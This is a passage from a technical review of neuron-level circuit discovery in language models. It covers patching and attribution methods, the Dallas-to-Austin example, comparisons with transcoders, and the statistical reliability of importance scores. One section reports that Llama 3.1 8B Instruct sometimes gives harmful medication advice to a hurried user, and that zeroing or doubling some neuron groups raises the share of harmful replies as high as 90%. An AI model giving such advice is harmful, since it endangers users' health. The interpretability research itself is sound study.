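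*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the same point about routes through a model, where the effect of intervening on one route can depend on another route into the same component. It proposes training a separate neural network on circuits from many models and tasks, so that it can predict the circuit for a new case. In preliminary tests, this was competitive with methods that find each circuit from scratch.

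### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested sets of individual feedforward neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from the four sentence templates of the subject-verb agreement test. For each template, they averaged every node's score over 300 pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts and selected the highest-scoring nodes. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs, using the logit difference between the singular and plural forms of the verb. They replaced the activations of nodes outside the set with their averages.

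They repeated this with other ways of dividing the model, including into the coordinates of each feedforward block's output. When they scored components with integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates that performed equally well.

They propose that the nonlinear function makes neuron activations a privileged basis, meaning that individual coordinates have a special role that the output's coordinates don't have. A neuron's output vector usually has some component along nearly all of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, so preserving one neuron's contribution can take thousands of output coordinates. The distribution of scores fits this explanation. Neurons' scores were more spread out than output coordinates' scores and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total.

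Relevance patching did better than integrated gradients and needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons selected this way gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. A five-token prompt has about 2.3 million feedforward nodes in this model, so the circuit contains roughly one in 11,000 of them.

The advantage of neurons over output coordinates also held when the researchers scored nodes without counterfactual prompts, and when they set ablated nodes to zero instead of their averages. In Gemma-2-2B the reduction in size was again about a hundredfold, and the pattern was the same in Gemma-2-9B.

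The result is strong evidence that a ranking can identify a small set of neurons that matter together, but those neurons carry only a narrow part of the behaviour. Sentences from one template share their structure, so a neuron fixed at its average still supplies what they have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural, not for producing a verb. The test sentences also came from the same templates as the training sentences. Both scores are ratios of averages, so a circuit could score close to 1 even if it overshot on some prompts and fell short on others.

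A circuit also includes connections, called edges. To score these, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and calculated how much of each neuron's score came from each earlier neuron:

edge score = (earlier neuron's contribution to the later neuron's activation / later neuron's activation) × later neuron's score.

In the toy model, N3 gets its whole activation from N1, so the edge between them carries N3's entire score of −2. The researchers kept the edges with the largest scores and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. About 10% of the candidate edges preserved more than 80% of the logit difference. They put this at about 100,000 edges, but they also report at most 500,000 candidates per example, and 10% of that would be at most 50,000. The best edge scores counted only direct influence between two neurons. Scores that included influence through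 intermediate neurons did worse, perhaps because they count some routes more than once.

### Neurons and learned features

Many researchers expected neurons to make poor circuits because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

f = g(W_enc × x + b), x ≈ W_dec × f + c.

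Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's output vector. Training favours an accurate reconstruction with few active features, but some error remains. A transcoder has the same form and also leaves some error, but it predicts a feedforward block's output from the block's input, so it approximates the block's computation instead of describing its result.

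With integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues needed somewhat more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to reach the same scores, but relevance patching closed the gap. If anything, the comparison favoured the autoencoders, because their reconstruction error, a whole vector, could be included in the circuit as a single node. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing such error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits in Pythia-70M.

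Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the Llama result. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Much of the conflict probably comes from different definitions of "neuron". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the procedure of Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of feedforward outputs, not hidden units. Pythia-70M is also far smaller than the Llama model, and the measure was a difference in probabilities.

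Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer a reason why neurons and learned features might perform alike. They compared the input and output vectors of each feature in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with those of every neuron in the same block. They counted a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, because the two respond to different inputs. In most of the transcoders, each feature in a distinct group closely matched a single neuron in both its input and output vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7.

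These "neuron features" made up a minority of each dictionary but over half of all feature activations in late layers. In Gemma 3, they accounted for 57.9% of late-layer activations in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. They were also the most reproducible features. In pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed, neuron features usually made up more than half of the features that appeared in both. When the researchers widened the dictionary to a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the block.

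Shabalin and Piotrowski tested which features matched the original block's computation by comparing how the transcoder and the block respond to small changes in their input. They measured the match with cosine similarity. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

This doesn't fully explain the tie in Llama, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski note that autoencoders trained on feedforward outputs contain fewer neuron features. Neuron features are also rare in early layers, and some learned features have no counterpart among the neurons. When the researchers looked for units that detect specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while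 the best neuron almost never did.

When the researchers replaced the feedforward blocks entirely, keeping only the most active neurons made the model's predictions much worse than using transcoders did. After they trained a linear correction for the output, the neurons gave predictions closer to the original model's, but transcoders still reconstructed the blocks' outputs more accurately.

### Small circuits and their backups

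In an ordinary model, nobody knows the right features in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a learned dictionary has found them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to fire at each token. Every feedforward output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors. A transcoder recovered these vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, against 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. Both scores were well short of 1, even though the model had exactly the structure these methods were designed to find.

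The circuits in this model were very small. For each of 16 prompts, the researchers added neurons one at a time until faithfulness reached 0.95, using beam search, which tries several combinations in parallel and keeps the best. They reached 0.95 on 15 prompts within a limit of 50 neurons, using a median of 12. Their measures were ratios of the correct token's probability, with ablated neurons set to zero.

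| Prompt | Next token | Neurons | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner" | table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| "The pirate looked at the map to find the hidden" | treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| "She brushed her hair and looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

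Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves 90% of the token's original probability. Even removing 20 neurons left 62.5% of it. The rest of the model can evidently produce the same answer without them, so the three neurons are not the only circuit for it. Some sets also gave a token a higher probability than the full model did. When all but 20 neurons were off, the probability of "chase" rose from about 82% to 91%, a faithfulness of 1.11.

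Only 40 neurons in the whole model fire at each token, which makes a median of 12 less surprising. Beam search also tests combinations of neurons, so it can account for interactions that a ranking of single neurons misses. Finding a small circuit this way therefore doesn't show that a ranking would find it too.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Most of each sparse neuron's activity was spread over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. If ordinary language models represent features similarly, keeping one feature requires keeping a group of neurons, which may partly explain why the agreement circuits in Llama need hundreds of neurons.

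Larger models have redundant components too. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models choose the right number of closing parentheses in a line of code. When four parentheses were needed, Pythia-6.9B was right 83% of the time. Scaling up the output of four attention heads raised this to about 100%, and so did scaling up four other heads. This experiment strengthened components rather than ablating them, but it shows that two methods can select different components that both matter.

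### How fast estimates perform on larger components

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a public test of methods for finding circuits. It treats attention heads and whole feedforward blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. (It uses "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector.) Each method supplies nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and the benchmark measures their faithfulness with counterfactual activations outside the circuit. Two scores summarise the results:

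- **Circuit performance ratio:** the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, and values above 1 are possible.
- **Circuit-model distance:** the area between that curve and a constant faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that every circuit reproduces the model's preference exactly.

Arora and colleagues ran relevance patching on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the circuit-model distance.

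| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients on edges, moving the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
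| Relevance patching of edges | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Scoring edges worked far better than scoring nodes, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. Plain attribution patching did as well on average as relevance patching, which is surprising because one can match exact patching much more closely than the other. On 100 name prompts in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the outputs of whole feedforward blocks and found a correlation with exact patching of 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The results don't conflict, since the models and components differ, but closer agreement with exact patching in one setting evidently doesn't guarantee better circuits in another.

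*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. The competition allows a more direct comparison because it includes both circuits built from exact patches of each edge and circuits built from integrated gradients. The table gives the circuit performance ratio.

| Model and task | Exact patching of each edge | Integrated gradients |
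|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 1.21 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 |

In two of three cases, the estimates gave the higher score, so knowing each edge's exact individual effect was not enough to choose the best set.

Many of these ratios are well above 1, so the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the whole model did. The highest was 3.20, for integrated gradients on the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where the same method had a circuit-model distance of only 0.04. If both figures came from the same circuits, the ratio could be at most 1.04, so they must come from different circuits. Presumably one set was built by preferring edges with positive scores, which leaves out suppressive edges, and the other by taking the edges with the largest scores of either sign. A high ratio therefore shows that a circuit contains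 components that help, but it is poor evidence that the circuit reproduces what the model does.

One of the three teams that entered noticed that some edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. It recalculated the scores on repeated random samples of the training data and removed edges whose sign was unstable. Its circuits had a distance of 0.08 or less in eight of the nine cases it tested. In the ninth, multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for simpler methods.

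Fast estimates can also fail. Rai and colleagues tried edge attribution patching on the parentheses task and report that it did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. They call this finding preliminary and give no figures, so it is unclear how badly the method failed or in which models. They switched to exact patching of attention heads and left every feedforward block intact, because patching those too would have taken too much computation.

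Even with exact patching, circuit size varied widely. With a head counted separately at each position, CodeLlama-7B needed 5 heads to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9 when the answer was three parentheses, and 152 when it was four. GPT-2 Small needed one head for a single parenthesis and 1,264 for three. The compactness of the circuits for subject-verb agreement may therefore be due as much to that task as to the method that found them.

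### Attention neurons

Almost none of this evidence concerns attention neurons. Arora and colleagues tested attention outputs separately, but those are coordinates of the vector that each attention block adds to the residual stream, after the output matrix has mixed the heads. When they tested feedforward neurons, they left the attention blocks running, so the 200 neurons carry the choice of verb only alongside every attention head in the model. Nobody has counted how many attention neurons that choice needs.

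The parentheses study and the benchmark ranked whole heads, and the transcoder and sparse-transformer studies analysed only feedforward blocks. Yu and Ananiadou came closest to testing attention neurons when they zeroed 300 value neurons together, two thirds of which were attention neurons. Their experiment resembles a completeness test for a mixed set. It doesn't show whether those neurons could produce the answer with the others ablated, or how much the attention neurons contributed to the fall in the right token's probability.

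## Giving ranked neurons a meaning, with the Dallas example

A ranking identifies a neuron only by its layer and index. To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers also have to work out what each top-ranked neuron responds to and what part it plays. Arora and colleagues tried this with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which seems to take two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. They sorted neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". This account is based partly on measurements and partly on the researchers' choices and a language model's descriptions of the neurons.

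| Step | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Score every feedforward node against the sum of the five largest logits | One score per node | Calculation |
| Keep nodes that score at least 0.5% of that sum | A shortlist | Calculation, with a cutoff the researchers set |
| Leave out 12 neurons | 257 neurons | Researchers' judgement |
| Keep neurons with meaningful descriptions | 23 neurons | A model's descriptions, researchers' selection |
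| Sort these neurons by role | Six groups | Researchers' judgement |
| Scale each group's activations and rerun the model | Five groups change the top answer | Measurement |

### From scores to 257 neurons

The researchers gave the model the question as a user message and began its reply with "Answer:". They scored the nodes with relevance patching, using zero in place of a counterfactual activation. They didn't score attention neurons, so their account leaves out how attention heads carry information about Texas to the last token.

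They attributed the sum of the five largest next-token logits, not a logit difference. In *ADAG*, which later tested the same question, the five most likely tokens were usually "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". A neuron that directly adds 1 to each of these logits scores 5 without changing the choice among them. A neuron that adds 1 to "Austin" and subtracts 1 from "Texas" shifts the difference between them by 2 but scores zero. Neurons that support plausible answers in general therefore tend to score higher than neurons that select "Austin".

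The 12 excluded neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Arora and colleagues judged that always-active neurons provide no useful information about a particular task. Comparing the original question with a counterfactual one about another city would have made much of this judgement unnecessary, because a neuron that is about equally active on both questions scores close to zero. Leaving the 12 neurons out makes the circuit easier to read, but it doesn't show that the model could answer without them.

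### Two ways to name a neuron

One way to interpret a neuron is to take the dot product of its output vector with every token's unembedding vector and list the tokens whose logits the neuron raises most. Another way is to run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the neuron is most active, and look for what they have in common.

Arora and colleagues took the second approach, using a public database from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It covers every feedforward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. For each description, a language model proposed 20 candidates, and a second model, called the simulator, tried to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate. The database keeps the candidate that gave the best predictions. Choi and colleagues found that their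 descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. This improved on OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which introduced this kind of scoring in 2023 and found that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly.

A description can score well and still be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given only the description "the word 'stop'" would predict activity at every "stop", including many where the unit is inactive, but its predictions could still correlate strongly with the real activations.

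Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are the hardest to name. Oskin attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. The passages that activate a polysemantic neuron most strongly may all involve just one of its triggers, in which case a description based on those passages will miss the other triggers.

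Arora and colleagues found possible cases when they traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems. One neuron in layer 21 contributed an average of 2.4% of the summed logits when the answer ended in 1, and 0.04% otherwise. Given one problem whose answer ends in 1 and one whose answer doesn't, there is a 99.9% chance that the neuron scores higher on the first. Yet its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Either the neuron responds to both, or the description is wrong. Either way, a researcher who selected neurons by description would have missed this neuron.

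The researchers sometimes found a better description by reading the passages themselves. In the circuit for subject-verb agreement, the automatic description of one neuron in layer 30 was about the names of scholars. The researchers concluded that the neuron responds to the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", which take a plural verb. The same neuron responds with negative activation to plural forms in other languages, such as the German "werden".

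A neuron's output vector is the same whichever trigger made the neuron fire, so the list of tokens it promotes can't show which meaning is relevant to a given prompt. The list may also be unreadable. In the transformers that Oskin trained to have clearer units, most feedforward units responded to a selective set of inputs, but only about half had outputs that matched a recognisable category of words. Reading outputs directly through the unembedding matrix failed in the middle layers, as the logit lens does in some models.

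### From 257 neurons to six groups

From the 257 neurons, Arora and colleagues picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by role.

| Group | Neurons | Notes on some of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | One relates to Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | One relates to statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | One relates mainly to Houston, the other to various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | None given |
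| Say a capital | 4 | All the descriptions include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | One relates to words ending in "un" |

The group names fit the question better than the neurons in them do. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and the one that responds to various places in Texas could just as well belong to the "Texas" group. The explanation also doesn't cover the other 234 neurons that passed the cutoff.

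The six groups match the ones researchers at Anthropic had found in a different model. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but it is weak evidence until the groups have been tested. They knew those categories when they chose and sorted the neurons, and with 257 descriptions to choose from, some were likely to fit.

### Scaling the groups

The researchers tested each group by steering, which means multiplying its neurons' activations by a number α and running the rest of the model on the changed values. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 sets the activations to zero, 2 doubles them, and a negative value reverses their sign. For each group, the researchers reported the model's top predictions at one value of α between −4 and 4.

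Scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the groups' names. When the "Texas" group was suppressed, for example, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. These results are the strongest part of the account because the experiment could have shown that the descriptions were wrong about what the neurons do. A comparison with neurons that had similar scores but unrelated descriptions would make the results stronger.

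The "state" result has several possible explanations. Other neurons may also represent that the question is about a state, or "Dallas" and "capital" may be enough to determine the answer without those neurons. The group's effect may also have been too small to change the top answer. *ADAG* measured a probability of 96.5% for "Austin" on this question, with "Texas" next at under 2%. The gap between their logits is therefore about 4, so an effect that halved it would not change the answer.

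Large multipliers make the other results harder to interpret. An α of −4 moves an activation five times as far as switching the neuron off does. It also reverses the activation's sign, so the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, and the neuron might otherwise do this only on unrelated text. A changed answer shows that the group can influence the choice, but not how much it contributed in the ordinary run.

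### One neuron and 50 questions

In the next test, Arora and colleagues used less extreme multipliers. They took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, which is in layer 23, and varied its multiplier from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. They repeated this for 50 questions of the same kind about different cities and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question.

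In most of the questions, scaling this one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas"), so its role extends well beyond the Dallas prompt. The automatic description, 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', indicates when the neuron fires, but only the scaling test showed how it affects the answer.

Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. The result fits that interpretation, since a model might output "Texas" if it completed the first step but not the second. The result would also fit if the neuron raised the logits of capitals in general, while other neurons determined which capital belongs to Texas.

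### The same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Arora and colleagues set out to reproduce an account from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They considered neurons too polysemantic to interpret, so they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which can each write to several layers. They then labelled and grouped the important features by hand.

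Like Arora and colleagues, they suppressed each group and checked the answer, but they also measured how the other groups responded, which tests the links between the steps. Suppressing "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" features and left "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" features weakened "say a capital" features and left "Texas" features largely unchanged. Arora and colleagues report only the effects on the model's output, so for Llama the evidence for the order of the steps comes from calculated connections between neurons.

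Lindsey and colleagues also changed the intermediate step from Texas to California by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This test is demanding because it requires one particular answer, whereas many kinds of damage could make a model stop saying "Austin". The result supports a two-step process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though Lindsey and colleagues also found a "shortcut" operating alongside it.

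Using neurons avoids the reconstruction error that learned features leave, but neurons' descriptions are often less clear. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, which left less room to fit the labels to the results. They say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

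The Dallas example has since been used in other work. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, uses it to show how to steer groups of features, and interrupting the "capital" step makes the model answer "Texas". *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically and compares the Dallas prompt with one about Oakland. Features in early layers often carried over when the place names changed, with a 64% transfer rate, while those in later layers specialised in promoting particular outputs. The groups kept only 54% of the influence running from input to output, which the paper describes as an acceptable trade-off for a readable diagram.

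### Automatic groups and labels

*ADAG* is a 2026 follow-up by the same four researchers that replaces most of the manual work. For every neuron in a circuit, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five logits. Unlike the two usual ways of naming a neuron, these calculations can link it to tokens far from where it fires. If p is the cosine similarity between two neurons' input contributions and q the similarity between their output contributions, then

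similarity = 2pq / (p + q) if p and q are both positive, and 0 otherwise.

With p = 0.9 and q = −0.5, a plain average would be 0.2, but this formula gives 0. The formula therefore separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. An algorithm averages the similarities over many prompts and sorts the neurons into groups, but the researchers choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

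They then set each group's activations to zero on the Dallas question. The table gives the most notable results.

| Group set to zero | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| "Not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

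The effects match the labels, but only one of the 25 groups tested on this question changed the top answer. In the earlier study, five of six groups did, probably in part because the multipliers could be much stronger. On a question whose answer was Atlanta, the model usually preferred "Georgia". Of the 20 groups tested there, only "state name bias" put "Atlanta" first when switched off, as its label would predict. For the sum 18 + 24, no single group changed the top answer when switched off or doubled.

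The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had picked for the Dallas circuit. A simulator predicted each group's contributions from its description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. For inputs, a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 and the language model's averaged 0.774. For outputs, the model's descriptions scored higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. However, the model's scores are for the best of 20 attempts, and for outputs the same model also served as the simulator.

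The short labels can be unreliable. *ADAG* labels one group "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another. The input description for "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples alongside "Dallas". In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, switching off a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%, so the group must do more than its label suggests.

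A second application shows that a label can also suggest the wrong direction of effect. The researchers studied a prompt in which a user in a hurry asks which leftover pill to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes responds with harmful advice. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups and generated 50 replies under each change. The table gives the share of harmful replies for five groups.

| Group | Neurons | Set to zero | Doubled |
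|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 28% | 28% |
| "Pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, since the model gives more harmful advice without it. But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, when it should also have increased it. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful share, when it should have reduced it. The researchers suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" group is responsible for following instructions in general, which would explain why the model stopped giving harmful advice without it.

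## When importance scores do not show a mechanism

An importance score measures how much an answer depends on a neuron. A mechanism is an account of how the model computes that answer. It has to specify what each neuron responds to, what it computes from that input and how later layers use the result. It should also predict what the model will do on new prompts. Even an accurate list of top-ranked neurons does not do any of this.

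### What a mechanism has to specify

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into an algorithm and a map from the activations of particular neurons to the algorithm's variables. Under this map, the algorithm and the model have to agree at every step. Suppose one neuron's activation stands for "the subject is plural" and a later neuron's for "the verb should be plural". Reading the first variable off the first neuron and applying the algorithm's rule should give the same value as running the model and reading the second variable off the later neuron.

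Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an explanation of this kind for a small model trained on Python code. They forced most of the model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has few connections. One task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. According to their account, the model works in three steps:

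1. A few coordinates of the residual stream mark each opening bracket.
2. An attention head attends about equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of these marks over the text.
3. A second head responds only when the average is high enough, and raises the logit of the double bracket.

For a fixed number of opening brackets, the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and unmatched opening brackets in an earlier code comment should make it mistake flat lists for nested ones. Both mistakes occurred, the first even with all the model's neurons running.

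No one could have predicted these failures from importance scores. If all the test prompts have the same length, an average is a count divided by a constant, so the first head could get the same score whether it averages the brackets or counts them.

### Selecting from hundreds of thousands of neurons

A ranking selects neurons for their effect on the output, so changing the top neurons together should have a large effect even if none has a special role. Suppose the patching effects of Llama-7B's 352,256 feedforward neurons at one position are random numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 logits, and that these effects add up. Patching 100 neurons chosen at random would typically change the logit difference by about 0.1. Patching the 100 with the largest positive effects would change it by about 3.7. A large difference between the effects of patching top-ranked and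 random neurons is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism.

Attribution patching partly answers this objection because it does not select neurons that are equally active on both prompts, however strongly they can affect the output. The selected neurons are therefore more relevant to the contrast between the prompts, but they are still chosen for their large estimated effects, so we should expect their combined effect to be large.

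A high rank on one prompt does not guarantee that a neuron affects the model's answers to other prompts, so such an effect is better evidence of a mechanism. Arora and colleagues found a neuron while studying the Dallas question, and scaling it also changed the model's answers to most of 50 similar questions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter baseline, in which researchers run the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent responses because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper similarly reports that some activations in a language model with random weights correlated with whether a film review was positive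 or negative. If a researcher tested 352,256 neurons unrelated to the behavior being studied at the usual 5% threshold, about 17,600 would pass by chance.

Correcting for the number of tests solves that problem. It doesn't help when an effect is well above chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a random network.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that several published circuits did far better than random ones, although they did not fully meet the paper's idealized criteria. Removing 20% of the connections in two of these circuits had little effect, so both included unnecessary connections.

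### Changes in the prompts and settings

A ranking also depends on the prompts and settings that produced it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used exact patching to measure the effect of every connection between attention heads and feedforward blocks in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. For attribution patching estimates, it often exceeded the average.

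Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts for each sentence template. With that many pairs, if the standard deviation equals the average, the standard error is about 6% of the average. But a cutoff determines which connections a circuit includes, so even small errors can change which ones are included.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each sample. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in either. The average was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that index, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The index was about 0.8 when the researchers reworded the prompts or generated new ones.

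The choice of settings could matter much more. On a task about choosing a later year, changing how scores were combined across prompts and what replaced the activations in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct produced two circuits with an index of only 0.086. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. On the task with John and Mary, every version disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between those circuits reveal little about circuits that work.

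Changing the counterfactual also changed the circuits, but this isn't always a sign of unreliability, because a different counterfactual can test something different, as the Colosseum prompts did. Instability is more worrying when the test is meant to measure the same thing and only the sample or an arbitrary setting changes.

Tests of a finished circuit have the same weakness. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that the measured faithfulness of three published circuits depended heavily on the details of the ablation. Under more precise tests, the circuit for the task with John and Mary was much less faithful than previously reported.

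### Neurons that recur within a task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined single feedforward neurons in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the neurons whose importance scores were in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. For each task, the researchers compared the drop in accuracy from setting its own circuit to zero with the drop from setting the other tasks' circuits to zero. They repeated this with attention heads and whole feedforward blocks in place of neurons.

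| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's selection that belongs to the task's circuit | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra fall in accuracy from a task's own circuit | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The larger components recur from prompt to prompt, but removing one task's circuit does about as much damage to the other tasks as to that task. High importance therefore doesn't show that a head or block belongs to a mechanism specific to one task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feedforward blocks. These may do general work that every task needs.

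The neuron circuits have the opposite problem, in that they are specific to their tasks but contain only a small part of what was selected on any one prompt. Removing a circuit damages its own task far more than other tasks, which would not happen with random neurons or generally important ones. This does not hold in every case, since removing the neuron circuit for the task with John and Mary left accuracy on that task unchanged.

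Recurrence was much lower for neurons than for larger components at every cutoff from 1% to 30%, which suggests that the low recurrence at 10% is not just the result of a generous cutoff. Most of the neurons selected at 10% may still be unimportant, since that cutoff selects at least 22,900 per prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 nodes for subject-verb agreement.

Another possible explanation is that a mechanism uses different neurons for different inputs. The neuron that Arora and colleagues found for sums ending in 1 should not recur for sums ending in other digits, so a list of neurons common to all addition problems would leave out much of how the model adds. Finding neurons specific to certain inputs requires grouping prompts by what the model has to compute, instead of averaging over the whole task.

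The selected neurons also depended on the scoring method. For the same task and model, the neuron circuits from integrated gradients and relevance patching had a Jaccard index of only 0.16. A researcher who describes the neurons from one method may be describing a set that the other mostly leaves out.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Better scores and more prompts would not help identify the mechanism if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested this with a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. When they tried to describe each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", an average of 536 descriptions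 fitted each circuit.

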